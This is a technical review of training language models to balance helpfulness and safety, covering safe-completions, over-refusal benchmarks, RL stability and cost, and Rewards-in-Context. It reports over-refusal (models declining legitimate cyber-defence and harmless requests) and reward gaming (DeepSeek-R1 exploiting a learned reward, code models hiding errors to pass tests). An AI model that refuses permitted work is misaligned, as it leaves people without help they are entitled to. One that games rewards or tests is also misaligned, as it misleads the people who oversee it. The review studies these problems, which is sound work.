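The Safe RLHF paper also compared one round of its method with training on R − νC for seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. But the seven values are widely spaced, and if λ converges, the final policy is also optimal for a fixed weight. The benefit may come from changing the weight during training, emphasizing safety more while the model is harmful and less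 once it isn't.

### Safe-completions: multiplying the two scores

Before it introduced safe-completions, OpenAI trained its models to either comply with a request or refuse it. This choice is hard when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI calls such requests dual-use, and its *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person might be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives.

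Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how much a request's wording can affect whether a model answers it. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to comply or refuse, two differently worded requests for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance. The model answered the more neutral request in full and refused the other.

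Their alternative judges the answer instead of the request. First, they fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. Then they use reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h · s

Here s is the safety score and h is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. An answer gets an s of 1 if it fully complies with the content policy, 0 if it severely or definitely violates it, and a value in between if it is borderline.

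In the cleaning-product example, multiplying the scores gives 0 for both the full answer and the refusal, and 0.16 for the partial answer. The table compares this with the other rules, leaving out the KL penalty. For the two limits, it shows helpfulness, because training maximises helpfulness within the limit.

| Rule | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, tagged prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Always refuse |
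| Llama 2, untagged prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Always the partial answer |
| Safety of at least 0.4 in every answer | Excluded | 0 | 0.4 | Always the partial answer |
| Average safety of at least 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% full answers, 40% refusals |
| Helpfulness × safety | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | Always the partial answer |

The mixture wins only under the limit on average safety, because the other rules judge each answer before averaging.

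Doubling every helpfulness score would not change which answer has the highest product, so developers don't have to match the scales of the two scores. But moving the zero point can change which answer wins. If helpfulness ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the refusal would score 1 and the partial answer 0.56. Ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero point, so developers can't simply multiply them together.

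The product also does not strictly limit harm. A detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, while a perfectly safe general answer with h = 0.4 gets only 0.4. Yuan and colleagues say they aim for strict adherence to the safety policy, but the product achieves this only if the grader gives real violations a safety score close to zero.

They also define helpfulness more broadly than the example does, so an answer can earn a high h indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. If the assistant refuses to give the recipe but explains how to store cleaning products safely, and the grader sets h at 0.5, the reward is 0.5, compared with 0.16 for the partial answer. This encourages responses like those of the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted in 2022 but had few examples of.

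### Safe-completions compared with refusal training

OpenAI built safe-completions into its GPT-5 models. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, but those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained two smaller models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. The smaller models had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data.

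The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt from each model. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. It then judged whether each answer was safe and, if so, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and was also more helpful.

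Much of the large gain on malicious prompts could come from better refusals rather than from helping people do harm, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2. The comparison also leaves unsafe answers out of the helpfulness ratings, so a dangerous but detailed answer doesn't raise a model's average.

OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The model previously had to refuse any request for advice on wrongdoing, but the new policy restricts only answers that would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. Some of the extra helpfulness may come from this change, especially in the comparison between o3 and GPT-5.

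Human reviewers provide a useful check because they never saw OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, the results were as follows.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they considered helpfulness and safety together.

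Yuan and colleagues then had a grader that hadn't seen the content policy rate each unsafe answer by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, safe-completions made the unsafe answers less serious overall. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled pair, safety dropped slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

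A plausible reason for the milder failures is that a refusal-trained model that misjudges a request answers it in full. A model that has learned to leave out operational detail may make the same mistake, but its answer is less useful to someone planning harm.

### Whether the trade-off is fixed

In the controlled comparison, training with safe-completions made the model more helpful and, on dual-use prompts, safer. The refusal-trained model was therefore below the Pareto front on those prompts, and the better training brought the model closer to the front rather than shifting the front itself.

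Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that training prompts create much of the apparent limit. If a prompt has only a harmful purpose, sampling more answers won't produce one that is both safe and very helpful.

They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt. On safety prompts, over 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and the proportion at each score barely changed with more samples. This is weak evidence, because drawing more samples from the same model shouldn't change how often it gives each kind of answer. Their training results are more informative. When they trained Llama-3 on helpfulness and safety data together, using the best and worst answers from each set of samples, its helpfulness win rate stayed at 53–54%, compared with 50% for the starting model and 68% for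 a model trained only on helpfulness.

The MORA method rewrites prompts. It finds prompts that the model usually answers unhelpfully, and another language model combines each one with a different request. MORA keeps only rewritten prompts that produce both acceptable and unacceptable answers. It then selects the version with the largest reward gap between the best acceptable answer and the worst unacceptable one, and uses that pair of answers for DPO.

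For the cleaning products, a rewritten prompt might ask for a notice telling nursery staff which products to store apart, which the model can write both helpfully and safely. The original question still has no answer that is both helpful and safe, so the method gives the model better training examples without removing the conflict in that question.

When trained on both objectives at once, MORA reached a harmlessness rate of 96.54% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%, compared with 56.15% and 71.05% for ordinary DPO. The best competing methods had harmlessness rates near MORA's but helpfulness win rates of about 70%. These are large gains, but Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on plainly harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary instructions. A model can score well on both by telling the two kinds of request apart, so a harder test would include harmless requests that look dangerous.

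### Over-refusal in recent models

Refusing harmless requests is known as over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured it in 21 open-weight models, most of them from earlier generations, together with how often the models complied with harmful requests. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with a superficial resemblance to harmful ones:

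| Model | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B did better than Llama-3-8B on both, so a model can be as safe as Llama-3-8B without most of its unnecessary refusals. In one such refusal, Llama-3-8B declined to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech.

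The models differ in quality and training, so a better model can do well on both measures even if making it stricter would still involve a trade-off. The measurements of harmful compliance are less certain, because the two language models used to judge it often gave different results.

Changes between versions of a model come closer to showing the trade-off. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cyber-related tests in Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The two reports cover different tests, so Opus 5 may have the same problem with cyber requests as Sonnet 5.

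Results for reasoning models are similarly mixed. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several training methods on harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones. One earlier method caused few unnecessary refusals but gave little protection, while another gave strong protection but made models refuse many more ordinary requests. The paper's own method did better overall but still caused noticeable unnecessary refusals in some settings.

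*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports much better results for AI agents that use tools. Adding an explicit safety check and the option to refuse raised refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to over 90% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the models still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks, respectively. But the original agents had no way to refuse, so they started far below the Pareto front, with a lot of room to improve safety.

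Developers sometimes limit a model's capabilities deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included safeguards for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and limited the model's usefulness for developing frontier AI. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* (2026), users could not see when the limits on AI development were in effect. After researchers complained, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong trade-off" and promised to make the limits visible. Users would then know when the limits applied, but the model would still be less useful for that work.

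The conflict may be hardest to remove in cyber defence. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 requests for help from a student competition in which teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but 12.2% were refused. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses in a system) and zero for analysing logs. Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when students explained that they were defenders.

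Better training could probably remove the refusals that depend only on vocabulary. But an attacker can send the same request as a defender, with the same explanation. All three rules calculate a reward from the prompt and the answer, so the same answer would get the same score for both people, even if it helps one protect a network and the other break into one.

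## One reinforcement-learning run on a large model: its cost and its instability

After choosing a rule for combining rewards, developers still have to train a policy on the combined reward. Papers from 2023 and 2024 often describe this step as too expensive and unstable, even with a single reward. Zhou and colleagues argued against MORLHF on these grounds, and *Efficient RLHF* (2023) tested only a cheaper variant of PPO because of the "extreme cost" of training every parameter. If the complaint is right, part of the difficulty of training for several objectives does not come from conflict between them.

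### The steps of PPO

PPO uses at least four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and a value model (or critic), which predicts the score an answer will get. *ReaL* (2024) divides one training step into six calls on these networks:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model reads each finished answer and scores it.
3. The reference model calculates how probable it would have made each token, which the KL penalty requires.
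4. The value model predicts the final score at each token, so each token gets its own advantage.
5. An update to the policy changes the token probabilities according to these advantages.
6. An update to the value model makes its predictions more accurate.

Generating answers is slow because the policy produces one token at a time. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 sequential passes through the policy, while the reward model can process the whole answer in a single pass.

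To get more out of each batch, developers usually split it into several mini-batches and update the policy after each one. By the second update, the policy already differs from the version that wrote the answers. PPO therefore calculates a ratio for each token,

w = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

and maximises the average of

min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the token's advantage and "clip" keeps w within the given range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable.

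### Memory, and the price of another reward model

A network takes up far more memory during training than when it is frozen. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one. The 16 bytes hold the parameter itself, its gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter, and two running averages that the Adam optimizer uses to set the size of each update. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that gives:

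| Network | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | In training | 112 GB |
| Value model | In training | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 14 GB |

The total is 252 GB, so the networks alone would fill more than three 80 GB GPUs. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and the answers being generated.

GRPO removes the value model, which reduces the memory needed to 140 GB. If a program checks the answers and there is no KL penalty, training doesn't need the reward and reference models either, only the policy, which takes 112 GB. DPO needs the policy and the reference model, which together take 126 GB, so memory is no longer much of a reason to choose DPO over this kind of reinforcement learning.

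Dropping the value model also saves time. *Unlocking the Critic* reports that the median step in a PPO run with a 4-billion-parameter model took 582 seconds, including 151 to update the value model. Freezing the value model, which is not quite the same as removing it, shortened the step by 28%.

Another frozen reward model of the same size adds only 14 GB and one more pass over each answer. Safe RLHF needs this for its cost model, which *HybridFlow* (2024) describes as the same size as its reward model. A single value model can predict a weighted sum of any number of rewards. But if the weights change during training, as they do in Safe RLHF, so does the sum it has to predict. A separate value model for each reward would avoid this, but each would take 112 GB.

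A run costs more when a large language model does the scoring. *DeepTrans* (2025), a translation project, used eight GPUs to run DeepSeek-V3 as the reward model and another eight to train the policy. *Thomson* (2026) reserved 32 GPUs for a language-model judge throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. On a fixed budget, spending more on scoring leaves less for generating answers and updating the policy. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) examines this trade-off.

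### What runs have cost

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an earlier version of the reasoning model R1, trained on 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, and that R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same hardware. That is roughly 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) assumes, the two runs cost about $200,000 and $80,000.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest published study of how reinforcement learning scales. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes and combined the best choices into one called ScaleRL. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) report experiments small enough that a university group might afford them.

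| Run | Parameters | GPU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware RL* | 8 billion | H200 | 288 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, smaller model | 7 billion | H100 | about 610 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, larger model | 32 billion | H100 | about 11,300 |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 8 billion | GB200 | 100,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 660 billion | H800 | about 101,000 |

The GPUs differ in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, training one 8-billion-parameter model took almost 350 times as much GPU time as training another, mostly because the run lasted much longer.

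Reinforcement learning has usually taken a small share of the total training compute. Khatri and colleagues estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from ordinary text. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), reinforcement learning took 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or 1.4%, but that count leaves out discarded runs and the original pretraining. For *EngGPT2* (2026), all training after pretraining and the intermediate stages made up about 1.6% of the total.

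These shares may be too low for the most advanced models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for a model with about a trillion parameters and $0.9 million for one with 310 billion. Each step used about 25,000 answers and around 3 billion tokens. For the larger model, generating answers accounted for 43.8% of the cost, training for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

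But reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute compared with other ways to adapt a finished model. *Glasseek* (2026) reports that a search agent with 9 billion parameters took 240 GPU-hours of supervised training, then 1,536 of reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a separate policy for each choice of weights on the objectives has to repeat the reinforcement learning for each one.

### Noisy gradients

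Each update relies on a sample of answers, and small samples can be uninformative. Suppose a policy solves a maths problem 10% of the time, and GRPO samples 16 answers to it. There is a 19% chance that all 16 are wrong. If so, they all get the same score, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If the policy solves the problem only 1% of the time, the chance that all 16 are wrong is 85%.

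Khatri and colleagues found that the policy reached a higher final score when they left such groups out of the loss calculation. Larger batches also helped in the long run, although the policy learned more slowly at first with the larger batch. The researchers estimated that the share of correct answers would level off at 61% with 768 answers per batch and at 64.5% with 2,048 prompts per batch, a difference larger than their error margin of 2 percentage points.

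Very long answers can shrink the effective batch, because an answer cut off at the length limit may contribute nothing to the update. In runs with 768 answers per batch, training usually became unstable once 10–15% of the answers hit the limit, and performance didn't recover without intervention.

The ratio w adds another kind of noise. Weighting old answers by this ratio, a technique called importance sampling, is meant to estimate what the new policy would have achieved. The estimate requires averaging over many samples, but each token in an answer is only one sample from the tokens the policy could have chosen. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the resulting noise builds up over long answers and can cause training to collapse irreversibly.

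Their alternative, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer:

s = ( π_new(answer) / π_old(answer) )^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens. The root is necessary because tiny changes multiply. If every token in an answer of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.2% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 7.4 times as probable, but s is only 1.002. GSPO then clips whole answers instead of tokens. In an experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same compute, even though it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens.

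It's unclear whether GSPO works because of its new ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from GSPO's update but kept the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with GSPO's. This suggests that GSPO works mainly because clipping excludes answers the policy has moved too far from.

### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer alternatives. Researchers track this loss of variety with entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. If every answer to a prompt is the same, the scores are too, and GRPO has no differences in score to learn from.

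This matters when training for several objectives because training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never gives. Suppose training has taught an assistant to refuse almost every question about cleaning products, and it now gives the partial answer only 1% of the time. In that case, 85% of groups of 16 sampled answers won't include the partial answer. Even if developers switch to a reward that ranks it first, the policy will be slow to return to it.

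Clipping can make the problem worse. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before clipping stops it, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. A common remedy is to raise the upper limit without changing the lower one. Khatri and colleagues found that the upper limit affected final performance as well as the speed of learning, and that setting it too low or too high did harm.

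Entropy fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, including the successful ones, so falling entropy isn't always a sign of trouble. Their runs with small and large batches had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the large-batch runs did much better on other tests. Entropy can also rise too far, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes adjusting the clipping limits during training to keep it within a normal range.

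### Different software for writing and training

Developers typically use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the policy. The two programs do the same calculations in different ways, sometimes with different precision, so they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the policy's parameters are identical.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate this mismatch from the effect of updating the policy. For each token,

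π_new,train / π_old,gen = ( π_old,train / π_old,gen ) × ( π_new,train / π_old,train )

where "gen" and "train" stand for the two programs. The first factor is the software mismatch and the second is how much the policy has changed since it wrote the answer.

Both factors have to stay close to 1 because the reward applies to the whole answer, while the update works token by token. If the ratio for token t is 1 + δ_t, the ratio for the answer is the product of these terms. The update in effect approximates this product as 1 plus the sum of the δ_t. For 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.1. With δ = 0.002, the product is 7.4 and the approximation is 3, so the update no longer follows the reward reliably.

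The GSPO paper called token ratios fundamentally misapplied. The later paper, which several of the same researchers worked on, treats them as valid if the policy hasn't changed much.

To test their explanation, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,096 maths problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating answers at 8-bit precision and training at 16-bit. When they used each batch for only one update, plain training with the ratio as a correction was the most stable method. When they removed the correction, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed.

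Higher numerical precision can also help. In one of Khatri and colleagues' early recipes, computing the network's final layer at 32-bit precision raised the estimated final score from 52% to 61%. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, the change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

### Changing experts

Many large models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, known as experts. This saves compute, but it makes token probabilities less stable, because a small change in the parameters can send a token to different experts. According to the GSPO paper, about 10% of the experts that process an answer change after one update. The two probabilities in the ratio w then come from partly different networks.

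One solution, Routing Replay, records which experts processed each token and uses the same ones during the update. In the later Qwen experiments, this gave no benefit when each batch was used for only one update. With two or more updates per batch, the researchers concluded that stable training required both replay and clipping. With two updates, replaying the training program's choice of experts worked better than replaying the generating program's choice. With four or eight, the first method became unstable and the second worked better.

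Replay trains the policy with experts that it might not use when generating answers without replay, which is a drawback. The GSPO paper reports that its method makes replay unnecessary, because the probability of a whole answer changes less erratically than that of a single token.

Xiaomi instead froze the router. In a comparison run without freezing, the load on the busiest expert in one layer grew from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, and the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5% to 22%. Restoring the original router, with everything else unchanged, brought the load almost back to normal without affecting benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the router caused the imbalance. Freezing the router didn't prevent every interruption. Some batches still sent one group of experts over 30 times the average load, and the GPUs ran out of memory.

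### How well the complaint holds up

On stability, the complaint is now too strong. Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of a run with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

where R is the share of held-out problems solved, R₀ is its starting value, A is the level it approaches, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain is complete, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted this to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. With their estimates of C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70, the run had made 93% of its possible gain by halfway and 98% by the end. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimates of A differed by at most 1.5 percentage points from their central value.

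Older recipes did worse in the same tests. One based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A developer who tried reinforcement learning in 2023 may therefore have had good reason to call it unstable.

Researchers still disagree about which recipe to use. Khatri and colleagues found that GSPO sometimes failed suddenly in the middle of a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the smaller model but not the larger one, and they found no bug that would explain the failures. They prefer CISPO, which caps a token's ratio but never drops the token from the update. The later Qwen paper warns that keeping all the tokens can make training unstable. The two teams used different models and levels of precision, so a method that is stable for one team may not be for another.

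Cost is a better objection, but its strength depends on the scale. At $2 per GPU-hour, the smallest run in the table would cost less than $600. The cost is high if developers need dozens of runs or have to search for a stable recipe first. ScaleRL's longest run used less than a quarter of that study's total GPU-hours.

Most of the evidence for stability comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. Khatri and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and the later Qwen study gave 1 or 0. One ScaleRL run combined maths with programming and improved steadily on both. Each answer still had only one reward, so nobody had to decide how much correctness to give up for brevity or safety.

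For some programming tasks, the reward in *MiMo-V2.6* combines several objectives by multiplying the test result (1 or 0) by a score for the quality of the solution and a score for how the model worked. As with OpenAI's safe-completions, a zero on any factor makes the whole reward zero, so good style can't make up for code that fails.

For most of the other programming tasks, a grader ranks the answers that pass, and training shifts reinforcement towards the better ones. Suppose two of four answers pass. Each passing answer has an advantage of 0.5, and each failing answer has −0.5. If the grader gives the first passing answer a quality factor of 1 and the second a factor of 0.5, their advantages become 0.67 and 0.33. These still add up to 1, and the failing answers keep their negative advantages. Xiaomi's full method then adds a cap and re-centres the advantages.

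The grader's extra judgement seems to have made training more stable. In a comparison on programming tasks, answers quickly grew longer without the grader, and the gains in test results were hard to sustain. With it, answers lengthened slowly and the results kept improving. The grader also reduced workarounds such as hiding errors to pass a test. But it mostly chose between answers that already passed, so the two objectives could rarely conflict.

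Better numerical methods don't stop a model from exploiting flaws in a learned reward. Researchers training DeepSeek-R1 saw the model do this with a learned helpfulness reward. Its score rose, while its performance on complex reasoning could fall. If a program checks the answers to maths problems, a rising reward usually means that more answers are correct. With a learned reward, a smoothly rising score can be a sign of over-optimization. If several learned rewards are added together, a rising total can also hide a decline in one of them.

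## Rewards-in-Context: the cost of covering many trade-offs

The chemistry teacher and the parent of a toddler want different weights on safety, but an ordinary RLHF run trains the policy on one set of weights, and changing them later requires retraining. A provider who wants to serve both of them, and people who want weights in between, needs either many policies or one policy that users can adjust.

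### Counting the runs

If developers vary the weights in steps of 0.1, they have ten tenths to divide among the rewards, and MORLHF needs a separate run for each way of dividing them. With N rewards and steps of 1/s, the number of runs is

(s + N − 1)! / ( s! · (N − 1)! )

For three rewards and steps of 0.1, that is 12! / (10! · 2!) = 66.

| Rewards | Runs with steps of 0.1 | Runs with steps of 0.05 |
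|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 10,626 |

A coarser grid requires training fewer policies, but it can miss large changes in behavior. In the cleaning-product example with β = 0.1, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the share of full answers from 42% to 79%. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) also argue that small changes in preference can require a very different policy, and conclude that MORLHF does not scale to large networks. Many of the 1,001 policies would probably be almost identical, but developers can't easily tell which ones before training them.

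### Writing the rewards into the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, train a single model that reads the desired trade-off in its prompt. They start with an existing dataset of prompts and answers, and reward models score every answer. After rescaling each reward to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they add the scores to the prompt, each with a label. The model then learns to reproduce the answer from this longer prompt, with the loss

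−Σ_i log π( y_i | x, r_1, …, r_N, y_<i )

where x is the original prompt, r_1 to r_N are the answer's scores, y_i is its i-th token and y_<i stands for the tokens before that. This is ordinary supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. Bad answers are useful too, because they show the model what a low score looks like. Afterwards, a user can request an answer with particular scores.

The difficulty is that the most desirable scores are rare. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, most answers score close to average on both rewards. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, only about 83 of 160,000 answers would be more than two standard deviations above average on both.

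Yang and colleagues therefore use the trained model to generate new examples. For 20,000 prompts, they request a random score on one reward and the maximum on all the others. The reward models score the answers, and for the next round of training, each answer is labeled with the scores it received, which may differ from those requested. They discard any answer that falls in the bottom 70% on every reward.

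This filter favors answers that score very well on one objective over answers that score fairly well on both. It keeps an answer in the top 30% for helpfulness however harmful it is, but drops one that beats 65% of the others on both objectives. The filter made little difference in practice, since Yang and colleagues still got most of the improvement from the new answers without it.

### From weights to requested scores

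Users think in terms of how much each objective matters to them, so the method has to translate weights into scores. Yang and colleagues put each requested score on a scale from 0 to 1, call it z_i, and choose the scores that maximise

Σ_i w_i · z_i, subject to ( Σ_i z_i^p )^(1/p) ≤ 1

The constraint serves as an assumed Pareto front. With two rewards and p = 2, this front is a quarter circle, and equal weights produce a request for 0.71 on each reward. As p grows, the curve approaches the outer edges of a square, and the request approaches the maximum on both rewards. The real front may have a different shape, which may vary from prompt to prompt.

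For most experiments, Yang and colleagues used the square, adjusted so that the requests still depend on the weights:

R_i = r_max if w_i ≥ 1/N

R_i = r_min + N · w_i · (r_max − r_min) otherwise

The rescaled scores run from about −4 to 4, which gives these requests for two rewards:

| Weight on helpfulness | Requested helpfulness | Requested harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | −4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.8 |
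| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.0 | −4 | 4 |

Equal weights translate into a request for a score of 4 on both objectives, which is far beyond almost anything in the training data. No answer to the question about poisonous gases would score that high on both. The model has to extrapolate, and neither the weights nor the requested scores determine which objective it will fall short on.

The first and last rows each give one objective a weight of zero. In MORLHF, a zero weight on harmlessness means that training ignores harmlessness, but in Rewards-in-Context it means that the prompt requests the lowest possible harmlessness score. In one published example, a user wants to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists the false documents to obtain. With all the weight on harmlessness, it claims not to understand the question, which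 makes sense given that the prompt requests the least helpful answer possible. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice about applying with proof of identity and work experience.

With three rewards, the rule can also give users with different preferences the same request. If harmlessness has a weight of 0, for example, weights of 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.35 on humour lead to the same request as 0.35 on helpfulness and 0.65 on humour, because the rule requests the maximum score for any reward weighted above one third. Gu and colleagues criticise the rule for this. Their criticism is weaker for two rewards, where each choice of weights leads to a different request, but they found that even then the method covered the Pareto front poorly when summarising Reddit posts.

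### The figure of 10%

Yang and colleagues tested Rewards-in-Context on Llama-2 7B. As an assistant, the model had to balance helpfulness with either harmlessness or humour. When summarising Reddit posts, it had to balance faithfulness with a reward for summaries people prefer. In all four comparisons, the method produced a better front than MORLHF and rewarded soups, which trains one policy per reward and averages the policies' parameters.

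The claim that it needs only about 10% of MORLHF's GPU hours comes from the assistant task with two rewards:

| Method | Policies trained with reinforcement learning | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF, five choices of weights | 5 | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, no new answers | 0 | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of new answers | 0 | 153.2 |

The full method took 10.4% as many hours as MORLHF, but this percentage depends on the number of weights. The first two totals differ by three reinforcement-learning runs, so each run took about 285 hours. That leaves about 53 hours for the initial supervised training, close to the 54 hours for a similar stage of Rewards-in-Context.

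On these figures, a single MORLHF policy would take about 338 hours, and Rewards-in-Context would take 45% of that. Covering all eleven choices of weights with MORLHF would take about 3,200 hours, and Rewards-in-Context would take 5% of that. Training one model instead of five therefore accounts for most of the tenfold saving, and avoiding reinforcement learning accounts for a factor of roughly two. For three rewards, 66 runs would take almost 19,000 hours. Yang and colleagues ran MORLHF on three rewards only once, with equal weights, because of the computation required.

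These hours can't be compared with the H100 figures given earlier for single runs, because Yang and colleagues used older V100 GPUs and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

The quality comparison is harder to interpret than the compute comparison. In the summary task, supervised training on preferred summaries lowered the original Llama-2 model's high faithfulness score. MORLHF and rewarded soups started from the trained model, while Rewards-in-Context started from the original, which may explain some of its advantage.

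Rewards-in-Context also did badly with rewards that usually rise together. Yang and colleagues tried two pairs, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.35, and got no clear Pareto front from either. They suspect that the model learned to follow one score and ignore the other.

### Averaging separately trained models

Rewarded soups requires one reinforcement-learning run per reward, all starting from the same model, so five rewards require five runs instead of 1,001. If θ_i are the parameters of the policy trained on reward i, a user with preference weights λ_i gets the policy with parameters Σ_i λ_i θ_i. When the preference weights change, this sum is recomputed without further training.

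Rame and colleagues state the assumption behind this explicitly. For every reward R_k,

R_k( Σ_i λ_i θ_i ) ≥ Σ_i λ_i R_k(θ_i)

The averaged policy must score at least as well on each reward as the separate policies do on average. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network, but it tends to hold when the policies stay close to their shared starting point.

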